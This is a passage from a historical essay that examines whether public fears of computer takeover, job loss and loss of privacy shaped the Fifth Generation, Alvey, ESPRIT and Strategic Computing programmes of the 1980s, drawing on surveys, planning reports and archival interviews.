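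Survey figures compiled by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, in *Electronic Record Systems and the Privacy Act* (1986) show that the share of Americans who were "very concerned" about threats to their privacy rose from 25 per cent in January 1978 to 48 per cent in 1983. The share who saw computers as an actual threat to privacy rose from 38 per cent in 1974 to 54 per cent in December 1978, then fell slightly. Creative Computing's *How Much Privacy Should You Have?* (1976) mentions a 1970 Harris poll in which one American in three was personally worried about invasions of privacy, and one of the most common complaints was that computers collected too much information.

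In the 1983 figures, 68 per cent of the public believed that the use of computers must be sharply restricted in future if privacy was to be preserved. Without the privacy condition, the figure could easily mislead a historian of AI, because people were endorsing a limit on records rather than a halt to computers. People could also hold this view and like computers. *US weighs computers*, in The Christian Science Monitor, summarised an earlier Harris survey in which 60 per cent said that computers had improved the quality of life, while 80 per cent said that they made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly.

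| Survey | Nearest result to takeover | Jobs | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1971 (1,030 people) | 28% agreed that computers will take over our personal lives | About 70% agreed that computers will cause unemployment | 37% saw a threat to privacy; 53% thought breaches of confidentiality likely |
| *Creative Computing*, 1975 (843 people) | No statement on control; 92% of adults agreed that nobody can escape computers' influence | About 25% expected computers to take more jobs than they create | 26% of adults thought it impossible to design a system that protects private data |
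| Harris, 1983 (1,256 people) | No result reported on control by machines | No result reported | 48% were "very concerned" about threats to their privacy |

Only the Canadian survey allows a comparison of all three worries within one sample. Canadians were about two and a half times as likely to expect unemployment as to expect computers to take over their lives, and more than five times as likely to agree strongly about unemployment as about a takeover. The rows are not comparable because the questions differed and *Creative Computing*'s respondents were not a national sample. The figures come mostly from North America and Australia, with no Japanese respondents and no Europeans except the Germans in the 1975 survey. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how common fear of a computer takeover was in Japan, Britain or most of the European Community, where three of the four programmes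 began.

### What the newspapers printed

Researchers can use newspapers to count worries that no pollster asked about. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than three million *New York Times* articles published over thirty years from January 1986. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three online workers rated each paragraph's attitude from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One concern on the list was that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

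The study counted a concern as present if even one of the three workers had marked it. This generous rule was chosen after a check on another concern, military uses of AI. Requiring two votes missed about 40 per cent of the paragraphs that one vote caught correctly, while accepting one vote let in some mistakes. Even so, the study found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. As a share of articles about AI, the worry was more than three times as common in the most recent years studied as in the 1980s.

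The *Times*'s coverage of AI was more hopeful than fearful throughout, with roughly two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones. The concern that peaked in the late 1980s was that AI had made too little progress, which is nearly the opposite of takeover fear. In 1988 the paper reported that the AI industry had failed to deliver machines that could recognise objects or reason like people. "Space weapons" was among the subject terms most closely linked with AI between 1986 and 1989, partly because writers connected AI with President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. That link fits the fear of automated weapons better than the fear of takeover.

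These results start too late to explain why the programmes began. By January 1986 all four were running, and DARPA had published its plan more than two years earlier. For the years before 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short abstracts of *Times* articles. Between 1956 and 1986 they found 40 that mentioned AI, the first in 1977, and 247 that mentioned robots. Interest grew in the early 1980s, when the abstracts first included a worry that AI would take people's jobs and a report of a factory worker killed by a robot arm. Fast and Horvitz judged the material too sparse for the analysis they had done on the later years. An abstract can also omit a worry that the article discusses, so the 40 abstracts cannot show that the *Times* ignored machine takeover while governments were making their decisions.

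The count may also have missed older forms of the worry, such as Wiener's concern about a machine that faithfully pursues the wrong purpose, because the examples that defined loss of control for the workers were Skynet, the computer network in *The Terminator*, and the recent film *Ex Machina*. To test whether the trend held outside one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz compared it with Reddit posts and found a similar rise. But the posts date from 2010 to 2015, so whether the *Times* reflected public opinion in the 1980s remains an open question.

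### Films and the calendar

Films are better evidence that people knew the idea of a machine turning on its makers than that they believed it. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spacecraft's computer kills members of the crew. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity. A minister or research manager in the early 1980s could have met the idea without knowing the work of Wiener or Good. But seeing such a film doesn't show that someone thought it could happen, since people also pay to see films about ghosts and invading Martians without necessarily expecting either.

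The release dates rule out some claims of influence. *2001* came out fourteen years before Japan began the Fifth Generation project. It could have influenced every programme, but it came too early to explain why governments acted when they did. *The Terminator* was released in the United States in October 1984, a year after DARPA published its plan and eight months after the Council of the European Communities established ESPRIT. It cannot have helped to start any of the four programmes, though it could in principle have affected which projects they supported later.

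*WarGames*, in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, is the hardest case to judge because of its timing. It appeared in June 1983, after Japan had begun its project and Britain had announced the Alvey Programme, but four months before DARPA published its Strategic Computing plan. The film therefore came early enough to have influenced that plan, but only just, and its connection with computer security policy is better known. Its subject is also closer to accidental war than to takeover, since the computer can't tell the game it is playing from reality.

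### How public worry reached officials

Officials learned about public anxiety over computers, sometimes through surveys they had paid for. The Canadian survey belonged to a government department and treated fear mainly as an obstacle to people's acceptance of home terminals. It suggested that any programme to change the public's relationship with the computer might be a form of "therapy". The article on the Australian survey likewise warned that such attitudes could become a barrier to the spread of computers. This advice gave officials a reason to reassure people, but no reason to slow research or put conditions on it.

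The Harris survey included 100 members of Congress and top aides, who were close to budget decisions. Of these, 77 favoured federal rules on which kinds of information about a person an organisation could combine, compared with 66 per cent of the public. Harris's analysts called the public support for new rules "a mandate for initiatives in public policy". A widespread worry had reached legislators along with a proposed remedy, and both concerned personal records. Harris presented the results in December 1983, too late to affect DARPA's published plan but in time for the budgets that followed.

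A politician who warned of machines taking over in 1983 could have expected an audience to understand the idea, and perhaps a sizeable minority to be uneasy about it already. But surveys, article counts and films cannot show that an official took the fear seriously and changed a programme because of it.

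## Planning documents in Japan, Britain and the European Community

Officials wrote or approved the programmes' founding papers, so these papers are better evidence of official reasoning than any survey or film. But a plan contains only the reasons that the planners were willing to print for the people who controlled the money. Plans are most informative when they include a danger that the planners could easily have left out. A historian can then check whether the proposed research addressed it.

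### What Japan's planners wanted

Planning for Japan's Fifth Generation computer project began in 1979, three years before the project started. The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body supported by government and industry since 1967, asked a committee to work out what kinds of computer Japan would need in the 1990s. Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired the committee. Its findings appeared in English as JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), which was partly funded by profits from bicycle racing. The committee's official organiser was the electronics policy division of MITI, the ministry that would fund the project, so the planners were not independent of it. The 22 members of the main committee came mostly from universities, government laboratories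 and large electronics firms, with one each from a bank and a shipbuilder.

The committee started from four needs that it expected Japanese society to have in the 1990s:

- Farming, fishing, distribution, public services and office work had to become more productive, because they lagged far behind manufacturing.
- Japan had to compete abroad and contribute to international cooperation. It had little land and few raw materials but a well-educated workforce, so the committee wanted it to treat information as a resource comparable to food and energy.
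- The country had to save energy, since it met only about 15 per cent of its own energy needs and 0.3 per cent of its oil needs.
- It had to cope with an ageing population. The committee expected people of 65 and over to make up 12 per cent of the population by 1990, while medical costs rose and the workforce shrank in relative terms.

Foreign rivals appear in only one of these needs, but they matter more in the committee's account of why the project was significant. The committee wrote that Japan no longer had to chase the more advanced countries and should start to lead, and that the project would give the country "bargaining power". The Japanese planners thought their country had caught up and wanted it to stop imitating others, which was a milder concern than the fear of falling behind that later took hold in America and Britain.

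The proposed machine would store knowledge and draw inferences from it, whereas existing computers mainly calculated. People would use it by speaking, writing or showing it pictures. The committee measured its speed in logical inferences per second. An inference is a single step of reasoning, such as concluding from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" that "Socrates is mortal". Computers of the day performed roughly 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, and the committee wanted between 100 million and a billion. It also wanted a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would be 90 per cent accurate, leave people to correct the rest, and cost no more than 30 per cent as much as human translation. Prototypes of the whole system were due in 1990.

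### Computers that "turn against mankind"

None of these aims mentions a danger from intelligent machines, but the body of the report does. At the end of its discussion of the ageing population, the committee said that computers must be tools that can coexist with human beings. It called for great care in developing the information industry, both to prevent rulers from using computers "as a tool for governing people" and "not to let computers turn against mankind". The second phrase expresses takeover fear in a founding document of the first of the four programmes.

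A second passage sounds similar but is probably about malfunctions. Under the heading of reliability, the committee wrote that future systems should be able to prevent "the danger of a runaway computer". In the surrounding sentences, it wrote that computers were spreading into more areas of life, so a malfunction would do more damage, and that machines should detect and repair their own errors. As safeguards, it proposed devices to prevent malfunctions and "improved machine intelligence", which it would hardly have proposed if it feared intelligent machines.

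| Danger named by the committee | What it proposed | Nearest fear |
|---|---|---|
| Computers turn against mankind | Careful development; machines that are "usable and likable" | Takeover |
| Rulers use computers to govern people | Careful development of the information industry | Surveillance and state control |
| A runaway computer | Devices to prevent malfunctions; more intelligent machines | Accidents |
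| Computer crime and theft of secrets | Built-in protection against unauthorised use | Security |
| Foreign competition | Knowledge-intensive industries, with the project in the lead | Falling behind |

The Fifth Generation's planners knew of the fear that machines would take over and wrote it down before the project began. This meets a minimum condition for the claim that the fear influenced the project, but there is much weaker evidence that it changed what they planned. The committee listed 26 research themes in seven groups, ranging from machine translation to chip design, and none was about keeping intelligent machines under human control. The closest were methods for checking that a program does what its specification requires and for finding and repairing faults, which the committee justified by the cost and unreliability of software.

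Several of the committee's other requests would have alarmed anyone who took the danger seriously. Good's 1965 argument depended on machines that improve machines, and the committee asked for computers that could write and modify their own programs, help design new chips and handle matters of common sense without human instructions. It attached no conditions to any of this. It wanted people to keep the important decisions while computers supplied the information and made the judgements that needed only logic, but it presented this as a convenient division of labour rather than as a safeguard.

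Even without any fear of computers turning on people, the committee had enough reasons to propose the project's most distinctive feature, easy communication between people and machines. More people without training would be using computers, offices needed to handle speech and documents, and programming had become too expensive. The one argument that fear also contributed is that, after warning about rulers and rebellious computers, the committee wrote that fifth-generation machines should "therefore" be both usable and likable. The word could mean that, but likable machines would do more to calm the public than to restrain a machine that had turned hostile.

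The committee seems to have given the warning little weight. The summary at the front of the report repeats the four social needs and keeps the runaway computer, but omits the warning. JIPDEC reprinted the summary in March 1982, and readers who saw only that version learned nothing about computers turning against mankind. The planners evidently considered the idea fit to publish, since they had already printed it in the full English report, though they may have found it too embarrassing for a summary. The lack of any corresponding research is therefore stronger evidence that they gave the warning little weight than it would have been if they had never mentioned it.

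The chapter on social effects is almost entirely hopeful. The committee expected computers to take over physical labour and free people for work that only humans can do. Robots would work in mines, in radioactive places, on farms and in nursing. The committee did not list unemployment among the effects, perhaps because it expected a shortage of workers. It admitted that people already felt flooded with information and might come to doubt the value of information, which it thought would be bad for the technology's progress. It found the future society hard to foresee, but expected, with evident pleasure, developments that nobody had yet dreamed of.

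### What the visitors said in Tokyo

The planners presented their ideas to foreign researchers at a conference in Tokyo from 19 to 22 October 1981. The project did not start until April 1982, so objections could still have changed it. The minutes of the closing discussion, on the project's impact, appeared in a bulletin from JIPDEC (1982).

C. Read made the sharpest criticism. He directed a research organisation jointly owned by the major British banks and advised Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher on information technology, but he stressed that he was speaking only for himself. He told the meeting that governments and companies already used information about people in ways that threatened their liberty as well as their privacy, and that more efficient surveillance would make this worse. He said he favoured some "deliberately engineered bureaucratic inefficiency" because he knew of no better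 protection for his freedom. On jobs, he said that displaced workers had moved from farms to factories, and later from factories to services. Computers had now reached services, and he saw no other sector for workers to move into.

Read asked for new laws, specific social goals, and studies of how people should use the technology, to run alongside the engineering. He had "grave reservations" about the plan without such studies, but could support it enthusiastically if they were included. He also found it sad that the planners' social objectives included what he considered narrow economic views. Demands like his can shape a programme, but the fears behind them were of surveillance, unemployment and bad decisions by people. He wanted society to guide the engineers, and he did not suggest that the machines might stop obeying them.

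P. J. Riganati, a division chief at the US National Bureau of Standards, mentioned Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which a huge computer suddenly becomes conscious. He called this a light aside to his suggestion that computer designers could learn from the symmetry of the brain, and he drew no warning from it. When he turned to social effects, he talked about privacy, security and the movement of data between countries, and he asked whether the planners knew enough about the society they were going to transform. His reference to the novel is a small piece of evidence that the idea of a self-aware machine was familiar to people in the room and that at least one of them thought it suitable for light relief.

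In their opening remarks, none of the four foreign panellists warned that machines might escape control. Of the two from continental Europe, J. L. Lions, who headed the French computing institute INRIA, thought the planners had not consulted users enough. Norbert Szyperski, who chaired its West German counterpart, GMD, wanted more attention to the social side of technological change but spoke more about markets and cooperation.

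Social needs were part of the Japanese plan before Read's criticism. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which carried out the project, had a Social Needs Sub-Committee, according to the computer scientist Brian Gaines in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*. Its chairman, Hajime Karatsu of the electronics company Matsushita, lectured on social needs on the first day of the conference, three days before Read spoke. Karatsu's idea of a social need was also different from Read's. He valued an obedient computer because it would be easier to use. Gaines quotes him as promising that people would no longer have to adapt to the machine, because the machine would "follow the order issued by man".

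### Public goods, competition or kanji

Historians disagree about how far to trust the Japanese plan's generous language. Colin Garvey argues in the *Pacific Historical Review* that the Fifth Generation was open and aimed at public goods, while Americans portrayed it as an economic threat. Garvey's shorter paper, *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), describes the project's announcement as the start of a worldwide AI arms race that lasted more than a decade.

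The planning papers support much of this. JIPDEC published the plan in English before the project began, and the organisers invited foreign specialists to criticise it, including Edward Feigenbaum, who later warned Americans about the project. Two of the four social needs, saving energy and caring for an ageing population, had little to do with outcompeting other countries, and the committee hoped that automatic translation would reduce misunderstandings between peoples. Part of the American alarm may also have arisen because much of the press confused the project with another one. Gaines points out that MITI was paying for a separate project, begun in January 1982, to build very fast machines for scientific calculation that could compete directly with American supercomputers.

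Garvey draws this contrast too sharply, however. The Japanese committee promised its country bargaining power and listed international competition among its main purposes, which gave foreigners some grounds for concern. The visitors to Tokyo noticed this at once. Szyperski praised his hosts' openness, but he also called the project's name a very good piece of marketing and could not believe that Japanese companies would wait ten years before selling anything. Lions asked whether a country that cooperated with Japan would get all of the results. The project could serve the Japanese public and still threaten foreign companies, so Americans were wrong mainly in treating that threat as its whole purpose. Evan Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, also describes the project as an effort to overtake the American computer industry. But he finds that its vision of AI was more closely tied to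 social and economic life than that of American researchers, who failed to see how its goals differed from their own.

The linguist J. Marshall Unger gave a less flattering explanation in *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (Unger, 1987). He argued that Japan was "betting its future on artificial intelligence", in the words of his subtitle, largely because of its writing system. Written Japanese combines thousands of characters of Chinese origin, called kanji, with two sets of signs for syllables, and it was hard to fit on a keyboard. He argued that a machine that understood speech and ordinary language would spare the Japanese from having to change how they wrote. Unger attacked the belief that enough computing power would overcome the handicap.

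If Unger is right, the planners acted on a reason that they barely stated. The report's list of hopes for the office of the future begins with a system that processes Japanese "in a natural way", but that is one of four items, and the committee gave the script no prominence among the nation's needs. Gaines's rival explanation predicts the same technology. He argued that manufacturers would soon be able to make more chips than businesses could use, so they needed ordinary consumers to buy computers, and consumers would want machines that they could talk to. The published plan doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be true. Earlier drafts would help, particularly if one discussed kanji at length or showed that chip makers had asked for the emphasis on consumers.

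None of these explanations depends on a fear of machines. Garvey's arms race explanation does depend on a fear of falling behind, but mainly outside Japan. That fear explains other countries' responses to the Fifth Generation better than it explains the Fifth Generation itself.

### From Tokyo to the Alvey report

Britain's response began at the same conference, in Tokyo in October 1981. Japan had invited Britain to take part in the project, and the Department of Industry sent a group of academics, civil servants and business people to explore the offer. ICL, the largest British computer company, was negotiating with Fujitsu at the time to survive. The group concluded that collaboration would work only in narrow areas that individual companies had agreed on, and that Britain would do better to imitate the Japanese approach than to join the project.

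The British government set up a committee in 1982 under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom. According to a ministerial statement in Hansard, the information technology industry had asked for it. The government had also declared 1982 Information Technology Year. *Information Technology Year 1982* (1982), a Department of Industry leaflet, presents the technology as "the engine of economic growth for at least the rest of the century", an optimistic message that the minister Kenneth Baker wanted to reach everyone from schoolchildren to industrialists.

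Alvey's committee called its report *A Programme for Advanced Information Technology*. The programme that followed concentrated on four fields: advanced chips, software engineering, "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (the British name for much of AI) and communication between people and machines. In February 1983 Baker told the House of Commons that ministers were still considering the proposal because they risked spending the money badly. He said an investment of £350 million would determine much of the industry's research, so the government had to make the right decisions and had consulted the industries widely (Hansard, 1983). He also mentioned other consultations but did not say with whom.

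The British record contains little on social questions. The Alvey report had a heading called "Human resources", but the government's reply to it in Hansard (1983) was about training. Ministers pointed to a scheme they had announced in December 1982, which provided for 70 new university posts in the coming academic year and 1,000 additional postgraduate studentships, because they worried that Britain had too few people able to build the technology. Questions in Parliament also pushed ministers to hurry. In January 1984, the Earl of Bessborough asked in the House of Lords what progress the government had made, and congratulated it on starting with "reasonable speed" (Hansard, 1984).

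In a speech in Tokyo before the Alvey committee existed, Read, an adviser to the prime minister, had called for laws and social studies. The British government therefore had access to at least one person who could explain the case for conditions. In the launch statement of April 1983, the government gave competition as the reason for the programme and attached no such studies to it. Either Read's concerns did not reach the decision-makers, or they heard them and preferred to leave surveillance and jobs to other parts of government. Read had not raised the fear of an AI takeover, so in neither case would the decision-makers have been passing over that concern.

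Britain allows a better test because a private record survives. Before the launch, the industry secretary sent the cabinet committee on economic strategy *Advanced Information Technology* (Cabinet, 1983), a 15-page paper on the Alvey report that stayed closed until August 2013. It was written for ministers who had to agree to the spending, so it should be closer to their working reasons than anything said in Parliament. The archive catalogue lists its themes as science and technology and economic policy, which fits a decision about competition, but the entry is too general to rule out a remark about public fears in the paper or in the minutes of the discussion. If such fears influenced ministers, those documents should mention them.

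The government's reasons changed little once the programme was running. A panel that later planned its continuation wanted about $1.5 billion, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*. The state would pay more than half the cost of research but only about a quarter of the cost of applications, and industry would pay the rest. The panel wanted to ensure that the first programme's results were not wasted.

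### ESPRIT

The European Community's programme had the plainest purpose of all. ESPRIT's stated aims were purely industrial, with no social question among them.

Szyperski had already argued for cooperation in Tokyo, where he told the Japanese that Europe had to accept their challenge, that its position was not too bad, and that no single group would succeed on its own. His speech shows that the head of a leading European institute was thinking in terms of competition and collaboration more than two years before the Council adopted ESPRIT, though it does not prove that he influenced the programme.

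Mike Rogers, an official at the Commission of the European Communities, at some point owned a copy of the JIPDEC report, which warned of computers turning against mankind. The copy is now in a British computer museum, whose record of the booklet names him as the source. The record doesn't show when he acquired it or whether he read the page with the warning. Even if he did, the warning had no visible effect on ESPRIT's aims, whereas Japan's ambition to lead in computing plainly caused concern.

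### The Lighthill report and the opposite claim

Even if public unease did not start these programmes, it could have caused earlier cuts to AI funding. The best-known British cut followed a report by the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, famous for his work on fluid flow. Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, commissioned the report. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that the council needed help deciding on requests for AI funding.

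Lighthill (1972) presented the *Lighthill Report* as an independent account of how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading about it. He judged research by its usefulness. According to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025), he found that work on factory automation had brought real gains and that psychology and neurology had benefited from using computers. He was far more dismissive of "pure" AI research, most of which he thought was directed at building robots. The council published the survey as a "paper symposium", the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973), with comments by N. S. Sutherland, R. M. Needham, H. C. Longuet-Higgins and Donald Michie. McCarthy complained that Lighthill had named many authors but no specific papers, which made his judgements hard to check.

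Many people have blamed the Lighthill report for the dramatic slowdown in British AI research that followed. But Lighthill complained that AI had achieved too little. His doubts about the research gave people less reason to fear a takeover, since that fear depends on believing that intelligent machines are possible.

In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar shows that the report was less independent than it looked, because the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer about its direction. Agar also argues that Lighthill's criticism came from a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Since the published report hid the council's steer, it could also have hidden public unease, but the evidence so far suggests a more ordinary motive. The Royal Society's account mentions the council's worries about cost, and Agar's explanation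 concerns what science is for. To revive the claim about public fear, a historian would need to find evidence of it in the council's dealings with Lighthill before he wrote the report.

The recovery of AI funding is also hard to explain by public fear. Ten years after the council published Lighthill's criticisms, the government made intelligent knowledge-based systems one of the four main fields of the Alvey Programme. If public unease had caused the cut, that unease should probably have eased before the money returned. No good series of British surveys exists to check this, but American worry about privacy had grown. By 1983, however, expert systems had achieved some practical successes, and Japan had announced that it would build its next generation of computers around AI.

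## Archives and interviews on the US Strategic Computing programme

Japan's announcement also helped officials win support for the American programme, but some of them did not believe in the danger they described. Roland and Shiman uncovered this by interviewing many of the people who planned Strategic Computing and collecting unpublished DARPA papers. For the American programme, unlike the other three, historians can compare what officials told an audience with what they later said they had thought.

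### A history whose sponsor pulled out

In March 1992, Keith Uncapher, a DARPA contractor, approached Alex Roland, a historian at Duke University, about writing the programme's history. Stephen Squires, whose DARPA office was to pay for it, expected Roland and his research associate Philip Shiman to rely mainly on the recollections of DARPA's own people and to tell the story their way. The historians insisted on using other sources as well. The contract took eight months to settle, mostly because the two sides disagreed over who would control the findings. Duke offered the historians' best effort to explain the programme, while DARPA's agents wanted a manuscript that DARPA found acceptable. A later director, Howard Frank, decided that DARPA should not sponsor the book, because a favourable history would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. Roland finished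 the book without DARPA's money.

The quarrel is a reason to trust Roland and Shiman's independence, but it did not fill the gaps in their evidence. DARPA had promised them free access to its records. According to the two historians, nobody there explicitly refused them a file, though people mostly laughed when they asked for e-mail. They saw little sign that anyone wanted to hide anything. Staff could not see why historians wanted papers that had nothing to do with the story as the staff understood it. This matters for the history of public fear because an official who thought the story was about technology would have considered a memo on frightened voters irrelevant.

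More and better documents came from former employees' garages, attics and basements than from DARPA. These papers eventually matched the interviews fairly closely. Some of the same people supplied both, which makes the agreement less reassuring, but private collections reduce the chance that a single office removed all the embarrassing material.

### What Robert Kahn already wanted

Robert Kahn, an electrical engineer who had helped design the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, took charge of DARPA's computing office in August 1979, after a difficult decade for its researchers. At the start of the 1970s, about 60 per cent of the office's money went to basic research and 40 per cent to applied research. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, roughly reversed those shares. He made researchers state their milestones and explain how he would know they were making progress.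 By his own account, he was unimpressed when a delegation from the AI community told him that his job was to give money to good people without asking questions.

Kahn would accept the post only if the office's budget was increased. Heilmeier's successor agreed to this two years before Japan presented the Fifth Generation project in October 1981. By 1982 the budget had recovered to $82 million from its low point in 1979.

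Roland and Shiman give three reasons why Kahn wanted still more. He believed that computers would transform society and that the country needed a well-funded body of researchers to stay ahead. He also thought several technologies were close to major advances. The third reason, Japan, appeared only in 1981. Kahn did worry about foreign competition, and said that whichever nation dominated information processing would hold "the keys to world leadership in the twenty-first century". But he could have feared falling behind in this way without having a particular rival in mind.

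The idea may have been even older. Uncapher told the historians that he had suggested something like Strategic Computing to Kahn in the mid-1970s. He was recalling this about twenty years later and wanted the programme's story told, so his account proves little by itself. But it fits the rest of Kahn's record and Kingdon's pattern, in which a proposal exists before the problem it is later used to address.

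The researchers who stood to benefit were unusually close to the officials who funded them. Allen Newell, one of AI's founders, boasted that "the guys who ran IPTO [Kahn's office] were ourselves", and he regarded Kahn as the AI community's agent in Washington. This closeness helps explain why the wish to fund researchers persisted through every change in the programme's justification.

### Three drafts in thirteen months

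Robert Cooper became DARPA's director in July 1981, after running a NASA space centre and working in the satellite business. He asked his staff for new ideas, and Kahn proposed a major computing programme that autumn. Cooper liked it, partly because he thought too much of DARPA's computing money produced university papers and too little reached industry. The two men toured the country to test the idea. Researchers welcomed it, but companies showed little enthusiasm. Cooper then asked Kahn for a written proposal.

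Kahn finished his first draft in September 1982. He wanted to support microelectronics, supercomputers and AI, and he justified the cost by citing competition with Japan. He wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. They had already overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, and he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

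Cooper privately tried the idea out on influential members of Congress and their aides. They received it warmly but warned him that a request for $600 million or $700 million needed a clear, hard-hitting case. Cooper concluded that he had to promise military products. Kahn resisted because he thought nobody could say in advance what good research would produce. He liked to compare such demands to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find.

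The second draft, of May 1983, was a compromise. Kahn replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the outside stimulus, though he still called the programme "a fifth generation activity". He added three applications: a pilot's assistant, a system to help commanders manage a battle, and an unmanned underwater vehicle. The title, *Strategic Computing and Survivability*, alluded to gallium arsenide chips, which would withstand the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion better than silicon.

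Cooper was still not satisfied. When Kahn went into hospital for surgery in September 1983, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, an expert on chip design who had joined DARPA from Xerox the month before, to rewrite the plan. Working with a team at a contractor's offices, she reversed the order of the argument. Kahn had argued that better chips would make better machines possible, and that these would run the AI programs from which applications would eventually emerge. Conway started with the applications and used them to determine what the AI, the machines and the chips had to do. For instance, an unmanned land vehicle was to scout 50 kilometres across country. DARPA estimated that this would require an expert system with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100.

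Kahn found the new version "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the timetables that Cooper still wanted, but only if the plan carried no author's name. DARPA issued it on 28 October 1983, and Conway had some copies bound in expensive hard covers.

| Draft | Leading argument | Estimated cost | Military applications | AI topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | Competition with Japan | $648–730 million over six years | Mostly left for a later programme | 16 |
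| May 1983 | The Soviet Union | $689 million for the first phase | Pilot's assistant, battle management, underwater vehicle | 12 |
| October 1983 | What the armed services could use | About $600 million for the first phase | Pilot's associate, battle management, land vehicle | 4 |

The argument for the programme changed much more than the funding request. The cost in the May draft is the exact midpoint of the September range, so Kahn had probably kept his estimate while naming a different enemy. In May the applications were to receive $130.5 million, less than a fifth of the first phase. In October, when they were the main argument for the programme, DARPA gave them $6 million of the first year's $50 million. Most of the rest was for what Kahn had wanted from the beginning, which was research on chips, machines and AI, and the equipment to do it.

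The applications were more than decoration. Cooper had wanted practical results since he arrived, and he believed that specific military tasks would advance the research. He and Kahn supported the same budget for different professional reasons. But if fear of Japan or of the Soviet Union had determined the programme's contents, replacing one fear with the other should have changed the research much more than it did.

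### Playing the Japan card

DARPA officials made three arguments for the programme and changed the order to suit the listener. They told researchers first that the money would build up equipment and basic research, then that it would keep the country ahead of Japan, and last that useful military products would naturally follow. Researchers were easy to persuade because the new money would not come out of existing grants. Some doubted the claims about what the machines would do but regarded the exaggeration as DARPA's problem.

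The administration put the military products first. Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and Cooper's superior and friend, had brought Cooper in to help with President Reagan's defence build-up. The administration wanted technologies that the Soviet Union could not match quickly. Generals and admirals were unlikely to support a new kind of chip for its own sake, but they might support a machine that helped a pilot hit his target.

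Concern about Japan had the most influence in Congress. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the administration, and DARPA in particular, seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He said Japan was about to do to the American computer industry what it had done to American carmakers. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, but Battista recommended "a substantially higher" sum.

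Cooper did not share this alarm. He thought Japan had begun its project mainly to get machines that could translate its language. He and Kahn were among the Americans who went to Japan to assess the project, and they came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. Cooper still saw that the project could help him get new money. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told Roland and Shiman, and he admitted to using the argument "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. He said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for it. Congress approved the programme in the defence appropriations for 1984, which Reagan signed on 8 December 1983.

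Cooper's admission is the closest the American record comes to a confession about motives. It reflects poorly on him, which is a reason to believe it. But the historians interviewed him in 1994, when it was clear that Japan had not taken over the computer industry and it was flattering to have seen through the threat. Garvey observes that many Americans in computing rewrote history in this way. However, Battista's complaint from 1983 shows that a congressional aide thought at the time that DARPA was too calm about Japan, which is good evidence that Cooper did not invent his calm afterwards.

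Cooper cited Japan as a reason to fund Strategic Computing, and concern about Japan seems to have swayed some of the people whose votes he needed. That concern also affected other decisions in Congress, which suggests it was genuine. A 1984 law cut by two-thirds the antitrust damages that companies risked when they did research together, to help them compete with Japanese consortia. The fear of falling behind therefore helped to get Strategic Computing funded, even though Cooper was not especially afraid.

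### Feigenbaum's warning

Edward Feigenbaum did more than anyone else to spread the alarm in Congress. The planners of the Japanese project had consulted him and based it loosely on his expert systems. At the Tokyo conference of October 1981, he gave an invited talk praising the project's prospects and calling for more international collaboration. Garvey contrasts that talk with the warnings Feigenbaum began to give American computer scientists as soon as he got home.

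In *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that knowledge was becoming more important to a nation's wealth than raw materials. Japan had few raw materials, so in their view it had to dominate the computer industry and build a "knowledge industry" on it. They expected the country that led this industry to become the world's dominant industrial power. They concluded that the United States needed a large, concentrated project of its own, one essential to national defence.

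The first part of this argument was close to what the Japanese planners had written about themselves, since they too had noted their country's lack of raw materials and called information a resource. The conclusion about industrial domination was much less secure, because it assumed that the project would meet its goals, that AI would transform whole economies soon afterwards, and that the first country to succeed could keep the others out. Feigenbaum took a similar tone when he told a House committee that the "era of reasoning machines is inevitable". Many computer scientists thought he was raising a false alarm, but Congress took him seriously.

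John McCarthy, who had visited the Japanese institute, was unconvinced by much of the book. His review for the magazine *Reason* (McCarthy (1983), *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*) is dated 13 October 1983, two weeks before DARPA issued its plan. He noted that the project so far employed about forty engineers and computer scientists, all under 35 and on loan from their companies for three years. He had little doubt that they could build parallel machines based on logic programming, in which a program consists of logical statements from which the computer draws conclusions. He was much less hopeful about giving machines common sense, which he thought required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he asked at the institute who was working on that problem, he was told that no one was.

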